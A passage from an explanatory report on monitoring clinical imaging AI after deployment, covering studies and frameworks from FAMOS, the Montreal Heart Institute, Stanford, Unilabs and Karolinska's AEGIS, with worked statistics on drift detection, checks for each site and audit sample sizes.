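- It also reported an unfolded aorta, a widening of the vessel's curve that is common in older people, less often.
- The second product reported a mass in the centre of the chest more often.

Neither vendor updated its software during the study, so these signals came from changes in the patients or images, or from chance. The researchers did not correct for running many tests at once. Two products that each looked for 20 findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, would need 80 charts. If all the findings were stable and each chart had a 5% false-alarm rate, those charts would produce four false alarms on average.

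The researchers did not check whether the products were wrong more often after a signal or on the flagged images. Every X-ray had a radiology report, so they could have made at least a rough comparison, but they chose not to measure accuracy because their aim was to test the monitoring system. The study therefore cannot show how many alarms were false or how many faults the monitors missed.

The third monitor tracked agreement between readers and the AI. Agreement rose at only one trust, and even there one reader agreed more over time while another agreed less. Working conditions may help explain the rise. Radiology registrars at that trust fitted the readings around clinical duties and on-call shifts, so fatigue or lack of time could have made them more willing to click "accept". Experienced reporting radiographers did the work in dedicated sessions where agreement stayed flat.

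The buttons were also poorly suited to finding missed disease. "Accept" meant that the reader agreed with everything the AI had reported, so a reader could correctly accept a result that missed a tumour, as long as the findings it did report were right.

The clearest failure FAMOS found was in its own record-keeping. The data loss mentioned earlier limited the image and output results to the first trust. The researchers recommend keeping data longer and archiving it automatically. Mayo's experience supports this, because the team needed records of a long run of failures to find out why its artery tool was crashing.

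### Failed jobs and clinician ratings in Montreal

The Montreal Heart Institute runs three AI models on coronary angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. The hospital's monitoring figures appear in Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, a paper written largely by the people who built or use the platform.

Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, 92 of 607 AI jobs failed. According to the job log, all 92 failed because the study contained no diagnostic coronary angiogram. The platform rejected these jobs before analysis and showed the reason on the worklist, so that clinicians would not mistake a missing result for a normal one.

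The 15% failure rate therefore overstates the problem, because all 515 jobs with suitable images finished and the other 92 should not have counted as eligible. A trend monitor that counted those 92 would show a rise in failures whenever the hospital did more of some other procedure. Kadoury and colleagues do not say whether the hospital has changed its selection rules.

Clinicians can also rate each result. Over 13 weeks they rated 638, about 15% of those returned, and 140 of the ratings were negative:

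| Main complaint | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong image series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Result took too long | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

The 41 reported misses are useful leads because simply counting completed jobs would have recorded them all as successes. But the report describes no independent review of these complaints. Kadoury and colleagues also warn that clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases, so the ratings cannot measure accuracy. The rise in approval over the 13 weeks is as hard to interpret as the rising agreement in FAMOS.

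The clearest problems that monitoring caught were in models that had not yet shown their results to clinicians. The team audited every model on the platform and found that some heart ultrasound models lacked files they needed to run, and that one tool's information sheet named the wrong type of scan. The team requires each of these models to pass a silent trial before clinicians see its results.

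The time AI results take to arrive is worth charting separately, because a tool could have a perfect completion rate and high accuracy and still be useless if its results came after radiologists had finished their reports. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* reports that the consultant Sergey Morozov described such late results at a 2026 European radiology congress. He also spoke of a "drastic plummeting of the quality" when products moved from the laboratory to the clinic, but the article gives no figures for this.

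### Stanford and Unilabs

Stanford Health Care uses a framework that ties each measurement to a decision. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, recommend that every monitoring plan specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The framework covers all kinds of hospital AI, including generative AI, and has three parts:

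- System integrity covers whether the software is running, and whether changes to other hospital systems have affected it.
- Performance covers whether it remains accurate as patients and practices change.
- Impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Mayo's empty weeks would come under system integrity, and the decision to retire the prostate tool under impact. Naming a responsible person in advance seems especially valuable, because Mayo's artery tool generated many warnings before anyone worked out the cause. Keyes and colleagues offer their framework as a template based on experience at one academic centre, and acknowledge that hospitals with fewer resources may struggle with the cost and effort. Its use at Stanford shows that such a plan is workable there, but not that it catches more failures than a simpler one.

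Luis and colleagues describe how Geraldine Dean and colleagues at Unilabs have monitored AI over time, both for technical reliability and for how readers interact with it. The Royal College cites Dean's work for its division of monitoring into people, process and product. The programme's most striking reported result, which Balci gives second-hand, is that the agree button was inaccurate. If that account is right, the team caught a fault in a monitoring method rather than in an AI product.

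### Detection delay, missed failures and harm

None of these operational reports measured how long its monitoring took to detect a series of real faults. To measure that delay, a hospital needs to know when each fault began and when the alarm came. The start of a broken connection should be easy to find, because the logs record the last successful run. Mayo could probably calculate the delay for its two empty-week cases from data it already has.

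The number of missed failures is harder to establish. Hospitals can list only the faults that somebody found, so a short list may be a result of poor monitoring. To estimate what its monitors miss, a hospital would have to audit a random sample of scans from periods with no alarm, or introduce test faults where they cannot affect patients. FAMOS had the stored images and isolated set-up for a test with added faults, but its researchers did not run one.

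Ordinary incident reports will not fill the gap. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) notes that hospitals have traditionally learned of safety problems from clinicians, patients and families, and that existing safety systems struggle to detect AI risks. A family may notice when a patient gets the wrong drug but is unlikely to know that software failed to flag a scan.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those did not check continuously for drift. The survey covered AI in general, so the figure for imaging may differ. The review also describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use. Stable results like these are worth publishing too, because a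 record of failures alone would exaggerate how often AI deteriorates.

No report compared patient outcomes with and without monitoring. Mayo's 25-minute difference in turnaround is the closest to a measured effect of failure, but it concerns staff time, and Cook and colleagues did not measure how much time the new routing rules saved. The only patients in the evidence so far who clearly stood to benefit are the four with missed embolisms, whose cases were found through individual disagreements rather than a trend.

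## Failures that averages hide and designs that combine both methods

A hospital network can follow the right figure with good labels and still miss a serious failure, because better results in one place can cancel out worse ones in another. Suppose three hospitals share a bleed detector and its maker releases an update. The new version works slightly better at two of the hospitals but badly with the third one's scanner:

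| Hospital | Bleeds per quarter | Found before the update | Found after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 (90%) | 460 (92%) |
| B | 400 | 360 (90%) | 368 (92%) |
| C | 100 | 90 (90%) | 72 (72%) |
| All three | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The network's sensitivity stays at exactly 90% while the misses at Hospital C nearly triple, from 10 to 28. Even if sensitivity at Hospitals A and B had stayed at 90% instead of rising to offset this, the overall figure would have dropped only to 88.2%. That drop is less than two standard deviations, well inside the usual control limits, while the drop at Hospital C alone is six standard deviations.

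An average can also hide poor results in a small group of patients. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, Aidoc's detector found 85.7% of all bleeds at a trauma centre but only seven of the 13 in outpatients. Its sensitivity without the outpatients would have been about 88%, so including them lowered the average by only two points. Because there were only 13 bleeds in outpatients, the true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 25% to 81%.

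### Easy bleeds and hard ones

*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, shows how much performance can vary within one average. The study compared a year of a commercial detector's results with labels that GPT-4o had extracted from the radiology reports. Excluding uncertain and postoperative cases left 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed. The detector found 81.5% of the bleeds, compared with 93.6% in its FDA clearance figures, but its specificity was higher (97.4% against 92.3%).

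| Feature of the bleed | Better-detected group | Worse-detected group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Acute, 86.8% | Chronic, 66.8% |
| Size | Over 10 mm, 95.9% | Small, 75.2% |
| Spread | Several compartments of the head, 93.6% | One compartment, 77.8% |
| Place | Ventricles, 96.0% | Occipital lobe, 78% |

Chavoshi and colleagues also report that performance varied with patient demographics.

Some of the apparent misses are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o's specificity was 97% on 100 test reports. If it had been that low on all 48,208 scans, about 44% of the labelled bleeds would have been false, and even a perfect detector could not have matched 81.5% of them. Its specificity must have been higher on ordinary reports, but it is unclear how much higher.

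The figures by size imply that about 70% of the bleeds were small. Suppose that share drops to half, perhaps because the hospital starts to receive more major trauma, and the detector's sensitivity for small bleeds falls from 75% to 67% at the same time. Overall sensitivity would still be 81.5%, so the chart would stay flat even though the detector would miss a third of small bleeds instead of a quarter.

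A hospital cannot rely on a published study for its list of weak spots, because detectors differ in which bleeds they miss. In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, the pooled sensitivity of commercial products ranged from 83.5% for subdural bleeds to 94.8% for bleeds within the brain tissue. But *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that Viz.ai's detector found only 44% of bleeds in the ventricles in a random subset of cases, while the detector that Chavoshi and colleagues studied did best on bleeds there.

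### One monitor for each site

The obvious remedy is to give each site its own monitor. Researchers often compare monitors by their F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real changes that set off an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 of 100 batches of scans contain drift, and a monitor raises eight alarms, six of them correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67%. A monitor that raised an alarm for every batch would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, and its F1 score would be 18%. The F1 score is closer to the lower of the two values, so a monitor needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

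Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared pooled and separate monitors in a simulation, reported in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*. Their model uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will clear the cancer. They took its predictions for about 300 patients from four sources, treated each source as a site and inserted random values to imitate drift. The monitors used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each new batch of predictions with a baseline.

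| Monitor and its baseline | Recall | Precision | False alarms in stable batches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled monitor, all sites' earlier results | 55.1% | 91.2% | 7.3% | 67.1% |
| Site monitors, first batch after launch | 65.7% | 75.6% | 20.1% | 68.5% |
| Site monitors, all sites' earlier results | 90.1% | 63.2% | 34.8% | 72.3% |
| Site monitors, adaptive baseline | 81.8% | 71.3% | 20.7% | 74.3% |
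| Site monitors, own earlier results | 86.2% | 74.6% | 13.6% | 77.4% |

The site monitors' F1 scores were 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points higher than the pooled monitor's. The smallest gain means little, because every scheme's F1 score had a standard deviation of at least 15 points across the simulations. The largest is more convincing. It came from detecting more drift, but the site monitors also raised more false alarms. If the best four monitors made their mistakes independently, at least one would raise a false alarm in 44% of stable periods, compared with 7% for the pooled monitor. F1 obscures much of this difference because it doesn't count the stable periods in which a monitor correctly raises no alarm.

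The adaptive baseline is useful for a hospital that has no history with the product. It starts from all sites' results and gradually gives more weight to the hospital's own, but only while the monitor detects no drift. A decline too slow to detect could still shift the baseline and so appear normal.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues also count how many sites raise an alarm at once. Like registry comparisons, this helps to distinguish a local cause from a fault in the product without averaging the sites together. However, the data were limited, with baselines of only 11 and 14 patients at two of the four sites.

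### The price of smaller groups

A hospital can also split its figures by patient group, but collecting enough cases in each group then takes longer. In the earlier example of a hospital with five bleeds a day, staff needed 69 bleeds, or two weeks, to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If outpatients had 6% of the bleeds, as at the trauma centre, detecting the same fall among them would take more than seven months.

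Combining characteristics makes each group small. Two sexes, three age bands, four scanners and three reasons for the scan give 72 groups, with about 25 bleeds each per year. Collecting 69 bleeds in each group would take nearly three years. If each group's chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, there would also be three or four false alarms a year.

It seems more sensible to track a few groups chosen in advance, such as each scanner, outpatients and small bleeds. Small groups can at least reveal a large fall in performance. A fall from 90% to 60% would take roughly ten bleeds to detect, or about five weeks for the outpatients. To find a group for which the AI has performed poorly since installation, staff need to compare each group's results with a fixed minimum.

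### A child outside the tool's intended use

Splitting the figures further does not help a patient whom they leave out. In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of the child with a bleed, the triage tool was for adults only. (The guidance also calls the case an anonymised clinical example, but explicitly labels it hypothetical, so it is not evidence of a real incident.) The tool's measured sensitivity in adults could still have been perfect that day. A chart of completed results would also have missed the problem, because the child's scan was ineligible and so did not count as missing.

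Staff misunderstood what the tool covered, and a shared reporting list made it hard to tell children's scans from adults'. In the case study, the department keeps using the tool for adults and changes its reporting system so that every child's head CT automatically goes to the top of the list, whether or not it looks abnormal.

A simple rule could prevent this: software reads the patient's age from the image header and, if the patient is too young, displays a message that the AI has not assessed the scan. The rule checks every case without a second model or a confidence estimate. It works only if the hospital knows the tool's limits, which can be hard to find out. The Royal College cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and advises departments to get written confirmation from the vendor.

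### Four checks for one hospital

People who favour combining the two methods would match each kind of failure with the cheapest check that can catch it. For the hospital with 100 head CTs a day, assuming five minutes for each reread scan, a plan might look like this:

| Check | Failure it is meant to catch | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of every scan's age, body part, image series and result status | Technical faults and unsuitable patients | Only the rejected scans |
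| Trends in counts, outputs and disagreements, with a chart for each scanner | Sustained change | Investigating alarms |
| Random rereading of ten scans a day that both the AI and the report call normal | Misses that the AI and the radiologist share | About 6 hours a week |
| Same-day review when the AI flags a bleed and the report does not mention one | Urgent findings that the radiologist missed | About 3 hours a week |

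The two kinds of rereading take about nine hours a week, while rereading every scan would take 58. Same-day review is best suited to cases where a miss is most dangerous and treatment is still possible. Software can further narrow which scans get that review, as the alerts did in the pulmonary embolism study.

Results from one check can also be used in another. The number of scans that the automatic check rejects each day can be tracked as a trend, and a jump from two to 20 probably means that someone has changed a protocol. The daily reviews provide confirmed answers for the disagreement chart. If that chart raises an alarm for one scanner, the next random sample can include more scans from that scanner.

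The case for combining the methods still rests mostly on the weaknesses of each one alone. The Mayo Clinic and the Montreal Heart Institute both use several of these checks together, but neither has measured how many more failures the combination catches. A small department may also not have nine hours a week to spare. It would probably do best to set up the automatic checks first, since a rule about patients' ages costs little and works regardless of how many scans the department does.

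### Tracking agreement among the five networks

A monitor built to check single cases can also track trends. Fang and colleagues suggest following how often their five networks agree with the commercial bleed detector by day, week or month. A shift in the distribution of agreement could reveal a change in patients, scanners or workflow. The agreement rate is available before anyone writes a report, and radiologists' growing trust in the AI cannot distort it because the networks don't use the radiologist's opinion.

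Fang and colleagues did not test the idea, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. The most useful figure to chart is probably the share of scans where the product reports no bleed but all five networks report one. At 5% prevalence, that share is about 1.8%. Suppose the product's sensitivity drops by ten percentage points at the hospital with 100 head CTs a day.

If the newly missed bleeds are mostly obvious ones, the networks should still find them. All five agreed on 81% of the bleeds that the product had found. At that rate, the charted share would rise to about 2.2%, which the monitor would take about 70 days to detect. Tracking the share of scans flagged would take 204 days, while counting confirmed misses would take less than 70.

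If the newly missed bleeds are as subtle as those the product already misses, all five networks would disagree with the product on only about 19% of them, and detection would take more than three years. Tracking agreement is therefore better suited to detecting a bad threshold or a faulty update than a gradual loss of sensitivity to faint bleeds. The networks can also drift. A new scanner could make them less accurate without affecting the product, or it could cause the same errors in all six models and leave agreement unchanged.

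### Normal X-rays without a radiologist's report

Random audits matter most when AI issues reports by itself. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* examines a proposal for the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. AI would report those it classified as normal and leave the rest for radiologists. Doctors could still ask a radiologist to look at an X-ray the AI had reported as normal.

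UK radiation rules currently prohibit autonomous reporting because a human must sign off the report. In Europe, Oxipit received the first CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, also reports that Vara received certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal breast screens.

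For the X-rays that the AI reports, the hospital loses the disagreement rate and the radiologist's check on the AI. Staff can still chart the share of X-rays that the AI calls normal, but this mostly reflects the case mix. Incident reports are a poor substitute because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

High sensitivity can make the risk look smaller than it is. The paper cites studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. If half of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal and the AI's sensitivity were exactly 99%, it would wrongly call five abnormal X-rays normal and correctly clear 140 to 335 normal ones. That means 1.5% to 3.4% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. Some of the missed abnormalities might be harmless old scars, and the paper notes that definitions of "normal" differ between studies, so auditors need to define what counts as a miss before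 they can count misses.

### How many X-rays to reread

If radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal, the number they need depends on the miss rate that the hospital wants to rule out. If a share *p* of these X-rays contains a missed abnormality, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

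(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| X-rays reread with no misses found | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 hours |

If AI reports 50,000 X-rays a year as normal and radiologists find no misses in a sample of 300, that result is still compatible with up to 500 missed abnormalities a year. Finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 lowers that limit to 50. If the radiologists find one miss among 300 X-rays, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To keep the bound at 0.1%, they would need to check about 4,700 X-rays and find no more than one miss.

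The calculation assumes that the second reader notices every abnormality. If readers catch only 80%, a sample of 300 in which they find no abnormalities gives a bound of about 1.25%. Readers who know that the AI called every X-ray normal may search less carefully, so it would help to mix in some that it called abnormal and hide its results. The paper recommends giving radiologists some normal X-rays anyway, to maintain their sense of what normal looks like, and the audit sample could supply them.

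The bound is also an average over the sampling period and over all patients. If a fault raised the miss rate to 1%, a service that rereads 3,000 X-rays a year, or about 58 a week, would need about five weeks to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. A sample of 3,000 with no misses that includes 100 patients under 30 rules out only a miss rate above 3% in that group. Staff can sample more heavily where a miss would be worst, such as among smokers with a cough and weight loss, as long as they adjust for the heavier sampling when they estimate the overall rate.

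### From alarm to suspension

An alarm is useful only if the hospital has decided beforehand how to respond. The Royal College lists closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses. When the alarm could be false and the likely harm is small, it makes sense to start with a review, in which staff check the logs for a new scanner or software version and then reread a sample of the affected scans.

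If the fault is confined to one scanner or group of patients, the hospital can stop using the AI there and keep it for everyone else. The Mayo Clinic did this when it stopped sending very large images to its artery tool. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a similar rule for a sepsis algorithm. If periodic analysis suggests harm in one group, those patients return to standard care while developers retrain the algorithm on new data, and the algorithm stays in use for other patients.

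Suspending the AI makes sense when the fault affects all patients, or when staff cannot find the cause and a miss could be fatal. Suspension should come sooner when the AI reports autonomously, because no radiologist can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. It is also more disruptive, since every X-ray the AI would have reported joins the radiologists' queue the same day. A hospital without spare readers will be tempted to explain the alarm away, so it should arrange cover before switching the system on.

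Stopping the AI does not help patients whose bleeds it has already missed. Finding them means rereading all of its negative results from the faulty period, which would take about 106 hours if the detector had been faulty for two weeks at 100 scans a day. If the charts showed that the fault affected only one scanner, which handles a tenth of the scans, rereading would take about 11 hours. Splitting the trends by scanner can therefore save more time after an alarm than it wastes on false alarms.

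### Karolinska's AEGIS framework

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) turns such responses into explicit rules. The framework, from Sweden's Karolinska Institute, is for manufacturers that retrain a model as new data arrive. At each round, it assesses separately whether to release the new version and whether the version already in use is still safe.

For the new version, software works through a list of conditions and stops at the first that applies:

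1. Reject it if its performance on a fixed test set is below a safety floor.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is only just above the floor, or clearly worse than the original reference.
3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the incoming data have changed moderately or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
4. Approve it if it passes every check.

A separate alarm sounds if the version in use performs below a set minimum or too far below its approved level on new data, or if the data have changed drastically. The worst case is an alarm when the proposed update has been rejected, because the current model may be unsafe and has no replacement.

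The researchers tested the framework on sepsis prediction from patient records and on software that outlines brain tumours on MRI. They scored each version of the tumour software from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones. The seventh version scored 0.742. The framework rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, even though all were above the floor of 0.676. Comparing each version with the last approved one prevents a series of small declines from adding up.

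They also used real sepsis data from two hospitals to measure how many patients the drift check needs. The check calculates the share of 34 monitored features whose distribution has changed. That share crossed the lower threshold in 11% of trials with 200 patients from the second hospital and in every trial with 500. The check raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the first hospital, but by the sampling rule above its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. A department that scans ten patients a day would wait 50 days for a batch of 500.

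The rules sometimes produce odd results. In the sepsis test, a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% went to clinical review because it had fallen too far below the reference. The next version had a sensitivity of 69.7% but was approved, apparently because the framework skipped that comparison when the version in use triggered the alarm. The rules also leave a deliberate gap between moderate and drastic drift, so a change in 80% of the features would trigger neither conditional approval nor the drift alarm.

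Most of the sepsis faults were artificial, the thresholds are illustrative and nobody has used the framework in live care. The framework's drift check cannot detect concept shift. Afdideh and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's overall performance can stay the same while the cases on which it is uncertain change completely. They suggest adding a measure of disagreement between models, much as Fang and colleagues do. A hospital with a closed product cannot retrain it or approve new versions, so only the framework's alarm is directly useful to the hospital. Two of the alarm's three triggers need correct answers for the new cases.
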